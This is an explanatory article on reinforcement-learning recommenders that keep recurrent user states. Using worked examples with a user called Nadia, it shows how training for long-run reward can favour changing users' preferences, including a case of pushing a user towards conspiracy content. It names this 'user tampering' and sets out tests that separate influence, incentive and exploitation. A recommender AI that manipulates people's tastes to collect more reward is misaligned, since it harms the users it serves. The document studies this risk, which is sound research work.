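# Recurrent recommendation agents and their long-run effects on user preferences

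## What is a recurrent recommendation agent, and what is a change of preference?

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects items such as videos, articles or songs to show to a particular person. A recurrent recommendation agent is a recommender that keeps a running summary of each person's history and is trained by reinforcement learning. The summary is a vector of numbers that a recurrent neural network updates after each event and carries forward to the next. Reinforcement learning is a method in which a program learns to act so as to increase a numerical score over many steps. Because what people see can alter what they like, an agent whose score builds up over hours or weeks may score higher by changing its users' preferences than by serving the ones they already have.

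### One evening on a video service

Suppose Nadia opens a video service, which shows her a page with two cooking videos, a football clip and a chess lesson. Each video is an item, and the page is a slate. Nadia picks a cooking video, watches six minutes of it and ignores the other three items. Her click and her viewing time are feedback. The service adds them to her history, which is the record of what it has shown her and how she responded. *Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses almost exactly this setting, in which a user sees a page of k items, clicks on one or none of them, and then sees a new page.

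The recommender keeps a user state, a vector that summarises the history so far, so it does not have to reprocess the whole history before filling the next slate. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe a recommender in use at YouTube and treat this vector as a belief about the user. Such a belief can miss important differences between users. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends appear in the cover photos. Their histories match, so their user states can match too, yet an article on federal politics is more likely to interest Alice. The two students have different preferences. A preference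 is a person's own disposition to value or choose some items over others, and the recommender never observes it directly.

A policy is the rule that turns a user state into a probability of recommending each item. The YouTube policy chose among millions of videos. Reward is the number that training is meant to increase. YouTube's designers gave zero reward to a recommended video that the user did not click, and set the other rewards to reflect different kinds of user activity. The horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count toward the value of an action during training, and YouTube's covered between four and ten hours. A recommendation to Nadia at eight in the evening would get credit for what she watched until at least midnight.

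The discount factor, written γ, sets how much each later step counts compared with the step before it. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, give the standard formula for the discounted total that follows an action at time t:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Suppose another cooking video would bring five minutes of viewing now and two minutes at each of the next two steps, while the chess lesson would bring three minutes now and five at each of the next two. With γ = 0, the cooking video has the higher total, 5 to 3. With γ = 0.9, the chess lesson does, 11.55 to 8.42. The chess lesson scores higher once γ exceeds about 0.46. A recommender with γ = 0 is myopic, since its training counts only the immediate response. A long-horizon recommender is trained on reward summed over many later steps.

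If Nadia watches more after the chess lesson, the sum counts those minutes the same whether she liked chess all along or the lesson made her like it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) write that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well, provided the user stayed engaged.

### Predicting a click and choosing an action

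Many recurrent recommenders are only predictors. In *Session-based Recommendations with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Hidasi, Karatzoglou and colleagues (2015) trained a network to score every item by how likely it was to come next in a session. They tested it by feeding in events one at a time and checking whether the item people went to next was among the network's top twenty. Such a network does best when its output matches what people did. A slate filled with its top-scoring items will affect the people who see it, but the training error does not measure that effect.

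A reinforcement-learning recommender often trains on the same kind of logged data from earlier policies, but uses it to estimate how much reward follows from each choice and to make the better choices more probable. The slate Nadia sees now affects what she does next, and her response changes the user state from which the next slate is chosen. The recommender credits the first slate for rewards that come later. In reinforcement learning, an "agent" is a system that chooses actions for the rewards that follow from them, including delayed ones. Lin and colleagues exclude bandit methods, a simpler family of trial-and-error learners, from their survey because they don't consider them full reinforcement learning. Other researchers do speak of "myopic" reinforcement learning, so the boundary is partly a convention. The important distinction for studying changes in users is whether later reward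 counts towards the present choice.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a stricter definition, under which a system is an agent only if it would have arrived at a different policy had its actions had different effects. On this definition, a policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent, but the process that trained it is. Under a frozen policy, Nadia's user state still changes with every click, which can look like adaptation, but the rule that maps states to recommendations stays the same. In practice, it can be hard to separate a policy from the process that trains it. For example, the YouTube model trained continuously on new events during its live experiments, with a lag of under 24 hours.

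Recurrent recommenders were first built to predict behaviour. Hidasi and colleagues applied recurrent networks to session data in 2015, and Wu, Beutel and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Recommender Networks*, gave both users and films their own recurrent states in order to predict future behaviour. However, the survey *Deep Learning based Recommender System* (2017) cites evidence that a simple neighbourhood method, which recommends items found in similar sessions, could match the accuracy of Hidasi's network. Researchers had framed recommendation as a sequential decision problem since the early 2000s, but Lin and colleagues found only a few reinforcement-learning papers a year until 2017 and a marked rise from 2018. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (2026) still uses the same basic algorithm as the YouTube system to maximise reward over a trajectory of logged interactions.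 The safety literature dates from about 2019, when Stuart Russell warned in his book *Human Compatible* that a recommender can predict people better by making them more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, named the wider phenomenon of a learning system changing its own input data, and Kasirzadeh and Evans released a first version of their work on user tampering in 2021.

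### Five explanations for more chess

Three months later, chess makes up a larger share of viewing on the service, including Nadia's. The recommender may have changed people's tastes, but at least four other things could explain the increase.

The recommender may have learned a taste Nadia already had. She played chess at school and would have clicked on a chess video any evening, but the service rarely offered her one, so it had little evidence that she would.

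Nadia may instead have discovered a taste that she did not know she had. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, model this case precisely. A consumer has fixed tastes β, one number for each good, but does not know them. After consuming a bundle x she experiences utility

$$u = \alpha + x'\beta + \varepsilon,$$

where α is a known baseline and ε is noise, and from many such experiences she forms an estimate of β by least squares. Her choices follow the estimate, so they can swing widely while β never moves. The provider still has power over her, because the mix of experiences determines how fast she learns. Trying goods singly teaches her the most. Bundles built around already popular combinations slow her down, since she cannot tell which part of the bundle she enjoyed.

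A change of taste in the strict sense is a change in β itself. When the recommender's choices cause it, it is an induced preference shift. Ordinary examples often leave open whether a user's taste changed or she discovered a taste she already had. Chen, Li and colleagues describe a listener with no interest in Taylor Swift who happens to hear one song, likes it and wants more, and who may later tire of her after too much repetition. The boredom looks like a real change, but the first liking could be a discovery or a change. Their model applies in either case because it makes the reward a user gets from an item depend on her history.

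The menu may have changed. If the service licensed a large chess channel and promoted it to everyone, Nadia would watch more chess simply because each slate included more of it.

Finally, the set of users may have changed. If football fans leave, the average share of chess rises even though nobody's viewing has changed. Krueger and colleagues distinguish changes in who the users are from changes in a given user's interests, and they count both as auto-induced distributional shift when the algorithm's behaviour causes them. Their example is a media outlet whose inflammatory content attracts people with extreme views and drives moderates away. This may show up as an improvement in the recommender's measured performance.

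The following observations separate the explanations, at least in principle.

| Competing explanations | Observation that separates them |
|---|---|
| Different users stayed, against any of the other four | Follow the same accounts throughout. The rise disappears if only the mix of users changed. |
| Menu changed, against existing taste learned | Compare users with different histories. A general change of menu reaches all of them; a learned taste brings more chess mainly to those whose own responses pointed to it. |
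| Menu changed, against taste discovered or taste changed | Offer the same slate before and after. If only the menu changed, people choose chess from it no more often than before. |
| Existing taste learned, against taste discovered or taste changed | Offer the same slate before and after. Choices stay put if the taste was there, and known to the user, all along. |
| Taste discovered, against taste changed | Collect ratings straight after viewing, from the first lesson on. Under discovery, ratings of comparable lessons stay level while expectations catch up; under change, the ratings themselves drift. Clicks alone do not separate the two. |

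*Constructive Alignment* (2026) supports the same-slate test. It proposes that when researchers cannot observe preferences directly, they compare the choices that follow from them in a fixed decision context. Ordinary logs seldom contain such a comparison. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that the available options restrict behaviour, so a choice reveals a preference only among those options. Asking people can also be unreliable, because they may report their preferences inaccurately and the wording of a question can sway them.

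The available measures also disagree with one another. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) audited personalised news recommendation for 698 users and found that their stated interests often diverged from their clicks. The service also showed more varied items than people clicked, with a pooled entropy (a measure of variety) of 0.835 for items shown and 0.540 for clicks. A mismatch remained after the audit equalised the number of items. The profiles were snapshots with no record of edits, so these gaps are not evidence that anyone's interests changed. Drift inside the recommender is even weaker evidence of such a change. *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021), a thesis, tracked how the genre mix in user profiles moved away from its starting point during a simulated feedback loop. It cautioned that this was a change in the system's representation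 of taste, not in people's intrinsic preferences.

A field experiment shows how far good data can narrow the field. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a Chinese short-video platform that, for about a week in 2022, boosted clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. Each user in the treatment group received at most one boosted clip. Late-night use in that group rose 14.75% above the control group during the campaign, and it was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Random assignment and a fixed panel of 200,000 users make a change in who was watching an unlikely explanation. To separate the menu from people's response to it, the researchers split viewing in each category into two factors:

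$$\text{Played} = \text{Recommended} \times \text{Conversion Rate}$$

Here the conversion rate is the share of recommended videos that people played. The feed made a lasting shift towards categories close to celebrity entertainment, such as games, and the conversion rate rose in almost every category. Luo and colleagues conclude that the system had learned a taste that users already had but that it had been under-supplying. The effect persisted after the boost ended, which fits that reading. However, the particular videos within a category can change, so the conversion rate is not a same-slate test. A higher rate could mean that the videos were better chosen or that viewers' tastes had changed.

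### Influence, incentive and exploitation

If the tests indicate a change of taste and an experiment traces it to the recommender, that establishes influence. Further evidence is needed to show incentive, meaning that the recommender's training rewarded the change. It takes stronger evidence still to show that the deployed policy has learned to alter people's preferences in order to collect more reward later, which Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering. Whether any of these changes is harmful is a separate question.

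Influence is the easiest of the three to accept. Carroll and colleagues hold that any recommender policy, even a myopic one, will have some influence on preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes a loop that needs no long horizon. Recommendations nudge behaviour, and because behaviour and preferences affect each other, repeated nudging can change preferences too. Long-horizon training adds an incentive to change them. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because the catalogue holds more content for them, so a user who acquires such a preference yields more reward later. But when Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022, nobody had measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence occurred in practice.

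An incentive can also exist without affecting what a system learns. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick the behaviour up, and *pursued* if the learner does it. Driving away users who are hard to predict would raise a recommender's accuracy, so that incentive is present. A myopic learner may never respond to it, because the benefit comes after the steps scored in training. For a long-horizon learner, the incentive may be revealed but still not pursued if working out which recommendations drive people away is too hard or if other behaviours earn more reward.

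The three claims therefore need different evidence. Randomised comparisons of users can show influence, and an analysis of the reward and the horizon can show an incentive. For exploitation, Kenton and colleagues suggest testing whether a system would adapt if its actions had different consequences. For Nadia's service, this would mean retraining the recommender in a setting where chess lessons still make people fond of chess but the fondness brings no extra viewing. If the new policy stops promoting chess, the old one promoted it because the change in taste increased viewing. If the new policy promotes chess as much as before, the change in taste was a by-product. Researchers can run this comparison in a simulator, where they set how users respond, but not on a live service, where they can't control what people do with a newly acquired taste.

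## How does a recurrent network keep track of a user?

After each video Nadia watches, a recurrent recommender recalculates her user state, a vector of fixed length, using only the old state and the new event. The state must therefore retain anything from earlier evenings that will matter later. The 2019 YouTube recommender is convenient to study closely because Chen and colleagues published its update rule, which fits on one line.

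### The cell and its two gates

Chen and colleagues first tried the two most common recurrent designs, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). They settled on a simpler cell, the Chaos-Free Network, because it was stable and cheap to compute. It updates the state as follows:

$$s_{t+1} = z_t \odot \tanh(s_t) + i_t \odot \tanh(W u_t)$$

Here s is the user state, u is a vector that stands for the item the user has just interacted with, and W is a matrix of learned weights. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vectors z and i are gates, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. The update gate z sets how much of each number in the old state survives. The input gate i sets how much of the new item enters. The network computes both gates from the current state and the current item:

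$$z_t = \sigma(U_z s_t + W_z u_t + b_z), \qquad i_t = \sigma(U_i s_t + W_i u_t + b_i)$$

The function σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the matrices and the offsets b. Because the gates depend on the situation, a network can learn to let one kind of video change the state a lot and another hardly at all. Different numbers in the state can also fade at different speeds.

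Every user starts with a state of zeros. The cell receives the item and some context, such as the device and the time. The update leaves out recommendations that earn no reward, such as videos the user did not click, because Chen and colleagues assumed that people rarely notice them and are not changed by them. If Nadia passes over ten chess lessons, her state is the same as if the service had never offered them. This assumption saves computation, but a thumbnail may well affect someone who never clicks it.

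Laurent and von Brecht (2016) introduced the cell in *A recurrent neural network without chaos* to model text. They ran a small LSTM with no input and found that two starting states differing by one part in ten million were far apart after about 50 steps. With no input, the state of their own cell always decays to zero. Each number in that state rises when a matching feature appears in the data and then decays, so every active number can be traced to a cause. The practical difference between the two is smaller than the name "chaos-free" suggests, because when they fed real text to a trained LSTM, the text drove its behaviour and the chaos disappeared. *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the cell's simplicity to its structure, in which the term that carries new information depends only on the current input, and the old state can modify that term only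 through the gates.

To turn the state into recommendations, the YouTube system gives each item a second learned vector, v, and applies a softmax:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(s^\top v_a / T)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(s^\top v_{a'} / T)}$$

The product of s and v is the item's score, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Raising the temperature T, normally 1, spreads the probability more evenly across items. With millions of items, computing the full sum in the denominator takes too much computation, so during training the system estimates it from a sample of items. When a user arrives, a fast search finds the items whose vectors score highest against the state, and the system computes probabilities for those alone. A separate model then ranks these videos together with candidates from many other generators before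 Nadia sees her page.

### One number, four videos

A state made of a single number is enough to show how the memory behaves. In this example, positive values stand for topic A and negative values for topic B. The gates are fixed at z = 0.9 and i = 0.5, and the squeezed input, tanh(Wu), is +0.8 for any topic-A item and −0.8 for any topic-B item, so each A item adds 0.40 to the state and each B item subtracts 0.40. The catalogue holds two items, with v = +1 for the A item and v = −1 for the B item, and T = 1. Nadia watches three A items and then one B item.

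| Item watched | Kept from old state | Added by item | New state | Probability of recommending A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | +0.40 | 0.40 | 69% |
| A | 0.34 | +0.40 | 0.74 | 82% |
| A | 0.57 | +0.40 | 0.97 | 87% |
| B | 0.67 | −0.40 | 0.27 | 63% |

One B item cancels most of the effect of three A items. Order also matters. If Nadia had watched the B item first and then the three A items, the state would have ended at 0.78. This greater weight on recent events is called recency bias.

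A longer history does not help much. If Nadia watches nothing but A items, the state levels off at about 1.13, where the fading exactly cancels each new addition. If she then watches two B items in a row, the state falls to 0.33 and then to −0.11, so this recommender favours B even after a thousand A items.

The same fading makes distant events hard to learn from. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in the weight would change the result. The procedure calculates the effect of an early video by multiplying one factor for every step since. In the example the factor is z(1 − tanh²(s)), which cannot exceed 0.9. Across the last three steps of the table the factors are 0.77, 0.54 and 0.40, and their product is 0.17. A small change to the first video's contribution therefore affects the final state only 17% as much as the same change to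 the last video's. Over a hundred steps the product is at most 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.00003. Because of this vanishing gradient problem, training gets almost no signal that an event a hundred videos ago mattered, so the network is unlikely to learn to preserve it. If the factors were greater than 1, the product would explode instead, which makes training unstable.

Real networks can hold information longer than this toy example because they can learn gates closer to 1. With z = 0.99, the upper limit after a hundred steps is 0.37. Stacking cells also helps. Laurent and von Brecht fed a two-layer network a thousand words of text followed by blank input. The slowest-fading numbers held information for 10 to 20 steps in the first layer and about 100 in the second.

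### Recency bias on a live platform

In *Recency Dropout for Recurrent Recommender Systems*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2022) measured recency bias in a YouTube-style REINFORCE recommender on a commercial platform with billions of users. For an item that a user had interacted with k steps earlier, they added up the probability that the policy now gave to all items from the same provider. The total was about 6% for the most recent item and under 2% for items more than 100 steps back. It declined similarly when they grouped items by topic cluster instead of provider.

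Part of that decline reflects how people behave. In histories that Chang and colleagues collected from an industrial platform, 26% of consecutive items came from the same provider and 30% from the same topic cluster, so a recommender needs the last item to predict the next one well. The curve alone can't show how much of the decline comes from forgetting and how much from accurate prediction.

A simulation by the same researchers illustrates the second possibility. They created 100 items in 10 equal clusters and simulated users who stayed in their current cluster with probability 0.7 at each step and otherwise moved to another. A visit to one cluster lasted 3.3 steps on average, but over the long run each user spent equal time in all ten. A GRU network then learned to predict the hundredth item from the first 99. Its predictions were heavily concentrated in the cluster of the last item seen.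 This is correct for the task, because once the last item is known, the earlier ones give no further information about the next. Recency bias can therefore come from the training goal even when the network's memory is adequate.

Chang and colleagues propose recency dropout as a remedy. For each training example, they delete the most recent N items from the history, usually drawing N at random, and train the model to recommend the same next item from the rest. In the one-number example, deleting the final B item would mean training from a state of 0.97 instead of 0.27. The model then has to learn what it can from older events. When it serves users, it gets the full history.

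In the simulation, recency dropout made the predictions more varied and brought them closer to the users' evenly spread long-run interests. It reduced accuracy a little when N was small and more when N was large. With four or five items deleted every time, the predictions matched the long-run distribution almost exactly, so they no longer reflected what the user had just been doing. Deleting a random number of items reduced accuracy less than deleting a fixed number with the same average. Chang and colleagues also measured how strongly the network's final state depended on its earlier states. The dependence still shrank roughly exponentially with distance, but more slowly than without dropout, so dropout had reduced the vanishing gradient problem but not eliminated it.

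The same pattern appeared offline, on hundreds of millions of real histories of up to 500 events each and a catalogue of 10 million items. The policy spread its probability more evenly over recent and older interests. It also predicted the next interaction less accurately, so a developer who judged models only by that accuracy would have rejected the change.

Chang and colleagues then ran two live experiments. They deleted between 0 and 9 items per training example on the homepage, and between 0 and 99 on a short-form content service, where people get through many more items. The homepage test ran for four weeks, and its figures cover the last seven days. The table gives changes relative to the ordinary recommender, with 95% confidence intervals.

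| Measure | Homepage | Short-form service |
|---|---|---|
| Overall enjoyment | +0.12% (0.08 to 0.16) | +0.56% (0.26 to 0.86) |
| Daily active users | +0.05% (0.00 to 0.09) | +2.95% (2.03 to 3.89), counting only people active for over two hours |
| Variety of topics people interacted with | +0.07% (0.03 to 0.11) | +3.03% (2.75 to 3.30) |

The homepage gains are tiny in percentage terms, though on a platform of that size even 0.05% is a lot of people. The short-form gains are larger, but the user measure there counts heavy use, which doesn't necessarily mean users are well served.

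Enjoyment and daily users on the homepage also kept rising during the experiment. Chang and colleagues suggest a "user learning effect", in which people changed in response to the new policy. That would be a welcome case of influence. However, both models kept training on new data throughout the four weeks, so the rise could also have come from the recommender adapting to its users.

### A summary of evidence about a hidden user

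Because the recommender sees Nadia's behaviour but not her preferences, its problem is what researchers call partially observable. In the standard formal treatment, the user is in some hidden condition x. The recommender takes an action a, the user moves to a new condition x′, and the recommender sees a response o′. The belief b(x) is the probability of each condition given the whole history, and Bayes' rule updates it at every step:

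$$b'(x') \propto O(o' \mid x') \sum_x T(x' \mid x, a)\, b(x)$$

The sum is a forecast of the user's next condition. In it, T is the probability that action a moves the user from condition x to condition x′. O then reweights the forecast by how likely the observed response is under each condition.

Suppose the probability that Nadia is a chess fan starts at 20%. Fans choose chess from a slate 60% of the time, and non-fans choose it 10% of the time. If tastes never change, one chess click raises the probability to 60%. Now suppose that watching a lesson turns one non-fan in ten into a fan. After Nadia watches one, the probability is 28%, and a chess click on the next slate raises it to 70%. The extra ten points come from the recommendation's expected effect on her tastes. A correct belief about a user whose tastes can change therefore includes a forecast of how the recommender's choices will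 change them.

No platform can compute this update exactly, since nobody knows the true T and O for human beings. But a recurrent network has the same structure, combining an old summary with a new event to produce a new summary. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tested whether training on reward alone makes the network's summary resemble the belief. In one task, an agent at the start of a T-shaped maze got a single clue about which way to turn at the end of a long corridor. It earned its main reward only if it still remembered the clue when it got there. They compared the network's state with the exact belief using mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

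Reward and mutual information rose together during training. In the maze with a corridor of length 50, the best networks reached about 6.5 bits out of a possible 6.67, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. Lambrechts and colleagues then added hidden variables that did not affect reward. During training, information about those variables declined while information about the useful ones grew, even though the training did not specify which variables existed or which ones mattered.

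If the same is true of recommenders, a state trained on viewing time should come to hold whatever in a person's history predicts later viewing. That would include signs of a growing taste for chess, if chess fans watch more. The information can be spread over many numbers in the state, so no single number has to represent "likes chess". The policy can use this information without making an explicit forecast, by giving chess lessons a higher probability in the kinds of state from which lessons have led to more viewing.

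Unlike a video service, the mazes are small, artificial tasks. Lambrechts and colleagues also trained their networks by Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action, whereas the YouTube system adjusts its policy directly and learns from logged data. Lambrechts and colleagues expect similar results for methods that adjust the policy, but left those methods to future work.

Carroll and colleagues offer evidence closer to recommendation, though again from simulated users. In their model, the user has a hidden internal state that includes preferences and whatever else shapes long-run behaviour. Each slate can alter that state. Unlike the YouTube assumption, their model lets even the items the user does not pick have an effect. They trained a network using only past slates and choices and an assumed rule for how people choose. It predicted the simulated users' next preferences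 almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules of change. This network has an output labelled "preferences" because the researchers wanted to inspect it. They note that a designer could drop that output and predict behaviour alone, but would then no longer see the preferences behind it.

A belief is limited by the evidence behind it, so even an exact one could not distinguish Alice from Bob. Chen and colleagues call their state vector a belief, but nothing in the design forces it to behave like a set of probabilities or to be well calibrated.

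### What attention does differently

An attention model keeps the past events themselves and consults them afresh for each prediction. Kang and McAuley (2018), in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*, introduced an influential version called SASRec. It derives three vectors from each item in the history: a query, a key and a value. To predict what comes after the latest item, the model compares that item's query with the keys of all the items up to that point. Close matches get large weights, the weights add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

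$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Dividing by the square root of d, the vector length, keeps the scores from growing too large. In a recurrent network, information from the first of n items passes through about n updates before it affects the prediction, fading at each one. Attention connects the first item directly to the prediction. If the four videos in the earlier example had equal weights, the average input would be +0.40 in any order. The model could instead learn to put most of the weight on the first video.

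Self-attention compares every item in a user's history with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the history's length, while a recurrent network's grows in proportion to the length. SASRec therefore reads only the most recent items, up to 200 on a film-rating dataset and 50 on the others. Anything older is lost completely, whereas in a recurrent state it would have faded. Attention can also favour recent items even when the architecture doesn't push it to. Kang and McAuley found that SASRec did this, especially on datasets with few interactions per user. When they removed the information about each item's position, the attention weights became nearly uniform, so the model had learned this tendency from the data.

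State space models, such as Mamba, are newer recurrent designs that also carry a compact state from step to step. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, proved that in such a layer, the influence of a past input falls exponentially with distance if the factors that multiply the old state lie between 0 and 1. They saw the same decay in Mamba before any training, so it comes from the architecture and not only from the data. They also tested image classifiers that process a picture as a sequence of 1,024 pixels. Noise in the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67% to 13%, while noise in the first 32 cut it only to 66%. A transformer, a network built from attention, lost more from noise at the start. If recommenders share Mamba's weakness, a houseguest who borrows Nadia's account for an evening could affect her recommendations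 more than her whole first year on the service.

The two approaches increasingly overlap. According to *Scalable Sequential Recommendation under Latency and Memory Constraints* (2026), transformers have become the dominant design in sequential recommendation. *LASER* (2026) describes an attention system at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that handles very long histories by first compressing them in segments, which reduces computation. *Closing the Long-Short View Gap in Sequential Recommendation without Cached History* (2026) lists sampling, clustering and retrieval as other common ways to shorten a long history. Linear attention, a variant that needs less computation, returns to a recurrent state of fixed size. *SinkRec* (2026) reports that repetitive behaviour can take up too much of such a state and skew later predictions, so a fixed-size memory can give too much weight to old habits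 as well as to the latest click.

The choice between these designs seems to matter less than one might expect for a recommender trained by reinforcement learning. *State Encoders in Reinforcement Learning for Recommendation* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2022) compares seven ways of summarising history in the same learning system, by counting the clicks each earned from simulated users over ten turns. On music data, a GRU and a GRU with an attention layer on top did about equally well, and both beat a simple average of past items. On a smaller set of data about shopping for coats, a simple network fed with the average beat them both, although an average contains no information about order. These results show that the same training method can work with very different kinds of memory, but a test of only ten turns provides little evidence about long memory.

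Long-run reward can favour changing users, but a policy needs memory to time its choices to each person. Suppose that chess fans watch more than other people and that beginners' lessons turn some viewers into fans. To earn the most long-run reward, a policy has to show Nadia lessons while she is undecided and grandmaster games once she is keen, so it must be able to tell the two stages apart from her history. A policy with no memory would offer the same mix at both stages, although long-run reward might still favour a mix that shifts the tastes of the audience as a whole.

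Any summary that separates the stages is enough, whether a recurrent cell, attention or a plain average produces it. Carroll and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function from past slates and choices to the next slate, without specifying how the function works. A short memory also offers little protection, because Nadia's last few clicks may be enough to show that she is now a chess fan, even if the state no longer holds any information about the lessons that made her one.

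## Why can training for long-run reward favour changing the user?

Training can reward a long-horizon recommender for changing users' tastes, even if its designers don't want to change them and have no theory of how tastes change. This is because training makes a recommendation more probable when high reward tends to follow it. The YouTube recommender learned by REINFORCE, whose update rule takes a few lines to derive.

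### How a later click gives credit to an earlier recommendation

Let a trajectory τ be one run of user states, recommendations and responses, up to the horizon. It earns a total reward R(τ), and it has probability P(τ) when the policy has weights θ. Training tries to increase the average reward:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)$$

The gradient of J is the direction in which to adjust the weights. Because the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P, the gradient of J is also an average over trajectories, so training can estimate it from a sample:

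$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)$$

The probability of a trajectory is a long product, with one factor for each choice the policy makes and one for each response from the user. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the policy's factors depend on θ, so the user's factors drop out of the gradient. A recommendation cannot affect rewards that came before it, and on average those contribute nothing, which leaves the reward that follows. Chen and colleagues discount that reward to make the estimate less noisy, so the final rule uses the discounted total G:

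$$\nabla J \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Each recommendation becomes more probable in proportion to the reward that came after it. To see this with numbers, take a policy that chooses between cooking and chess and has a single weight, which sets the log-odds of chess. If chess has probability p, then ∇log π is 1 − p when the policy shows chess and −p when it shows cooking. Let p be 0.2 and ignore discounting. One evening Nadia starts with a chess lesson, clicks it, and clicks three more videos before midnight. G is 4, and the lesson pushes the weight up by 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. On another evening she starts with a cooking video and clicks three videos in all, which pushes the weight down by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Over many evenings, the average push from the first recommendation is

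$$p(1-p)\,(Q_{\text{chess}} - Q_{\text{cooking}})$$

where Q is the average total reward when the evening starts with that topic. Chess becomes more probable if evenings that start with chess earn more in total, even if people click the lesson itself less often.

Nadia's three later clicks may have had nothing to do with the lesson. REINFORCE still credits the lesson for them, and relies on averaging over many evenings to cancel out such coincidences. But if lessons make people fonder of chess, and they click more as a result, averaging does not cancel out the credit for those extra clicks.

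The factors that dropped out describe how users respond, including how their tastes change. The learner therefore needs no model of taste change, because the effect of any change is already in the rewards. The user is part of the environment, so Kasirzadeh and Evans treat user tampering as interference with the environment's transitions, which leaves the function that converts clicks into reward unchanged.

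Unlike the textbook rule, the YouTube system updates the policy only on recommendations that earned some reward themselves, so a lesson that Nadia ignored gets no credit for her later clicks. This favours topics that people already click. The calculations below use the textbook rule.

### When a changed user is worth the cost

Training for long-run reward favours changing the user when three conditions hold. Recommendations must affect the user's preferences. The user must be able to acquire a preference that would give the recommender more reward per step than it can get from her present ones. And the horizon must be long enough for the extra reward to make up for any reward lost while changing her preferences.

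To illustrate these conditions, the table compares two simple policies for an invented user. The recommender gets an average of 0.5 clicks each time it shows topic A. Topic B gets only 0.3 at first, but each showing makes the user like it more and raises the average for the next showing by 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.8.

| Horizon | Clicks from always showing A | Clicks from always showing B |
|---|---|---|
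| 1 step | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 steps | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 steps | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 steps | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 10 steps | 5.0 | 6.5 |

A myopic recommender keeps showing A because the first showing of B gets fewer clicks. Compared with A, successive showings of B gain −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and then 0.3 clicks each, so the two policies tie at five steps and B is ahead after that. Mixing the topics does not help, since a policy that shows B two or three times and then stops loses 0.3 clicks on those showings and misses the later gains.

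With an endless series of discounted steps, the total for A is 0.5/(1 − γ). For B it is

$$\frac{0.3 + 0.1(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \gamma^4 + \gamma^5)}{1-\gamma}$$

because each of the five increases lasts for ever once it arrives. B wins when the sum in brackets exceeds 2, which happens when γ is above about 0.71. At γ = 0.9, the value that *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* uses for music, B would be worth 6.7 clicks and A 5.0.

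The result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If B's maximum were 0.6, the break-even discount factor would rise to about 0.81, and if it were 0.5, no horizon would be long enough. The speed of change matters even more. If each showing added 0.01 instead of 0.1, the tie would come at 41 steps, and if it added 0.001, at 401. The YouTube system counted rewards over four to ten hours, or 40 to 100 videos at six minutes each. Building a taste could increase total reward within that window if the taste grows in an evening, but not if it takes weeks to form. This is because REINFORCE adds up the rewards it has observed, and here it stops at the end of the window.

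The arithmetic would be the same whether B stood for jazz or for conspiracy videos. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with a user called Bob, who becomes a conspiracy theorist if he is shown conspiracy content. His original self rates the first such recommendation at −100, and his changed self rates each later one at +100. Leaving him alone earns zero, so influencing him breaks even over two steps and earns more over three or more. The paper then gives another example with the same mathematical structure, in which the influence can seem desirable. Whether a change is good or bad therefore depends on facts that the reward does not include.

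In their analysis, the incentive arises because a recommender collects what they call real-time reward. Each click reflects the user's taste at that moment, so the total adds up clicks made while that taste may be changing. If all ten showings were scored by the invented user's initial taste, always-B would total only 3.0, against 5.0 for always-A.

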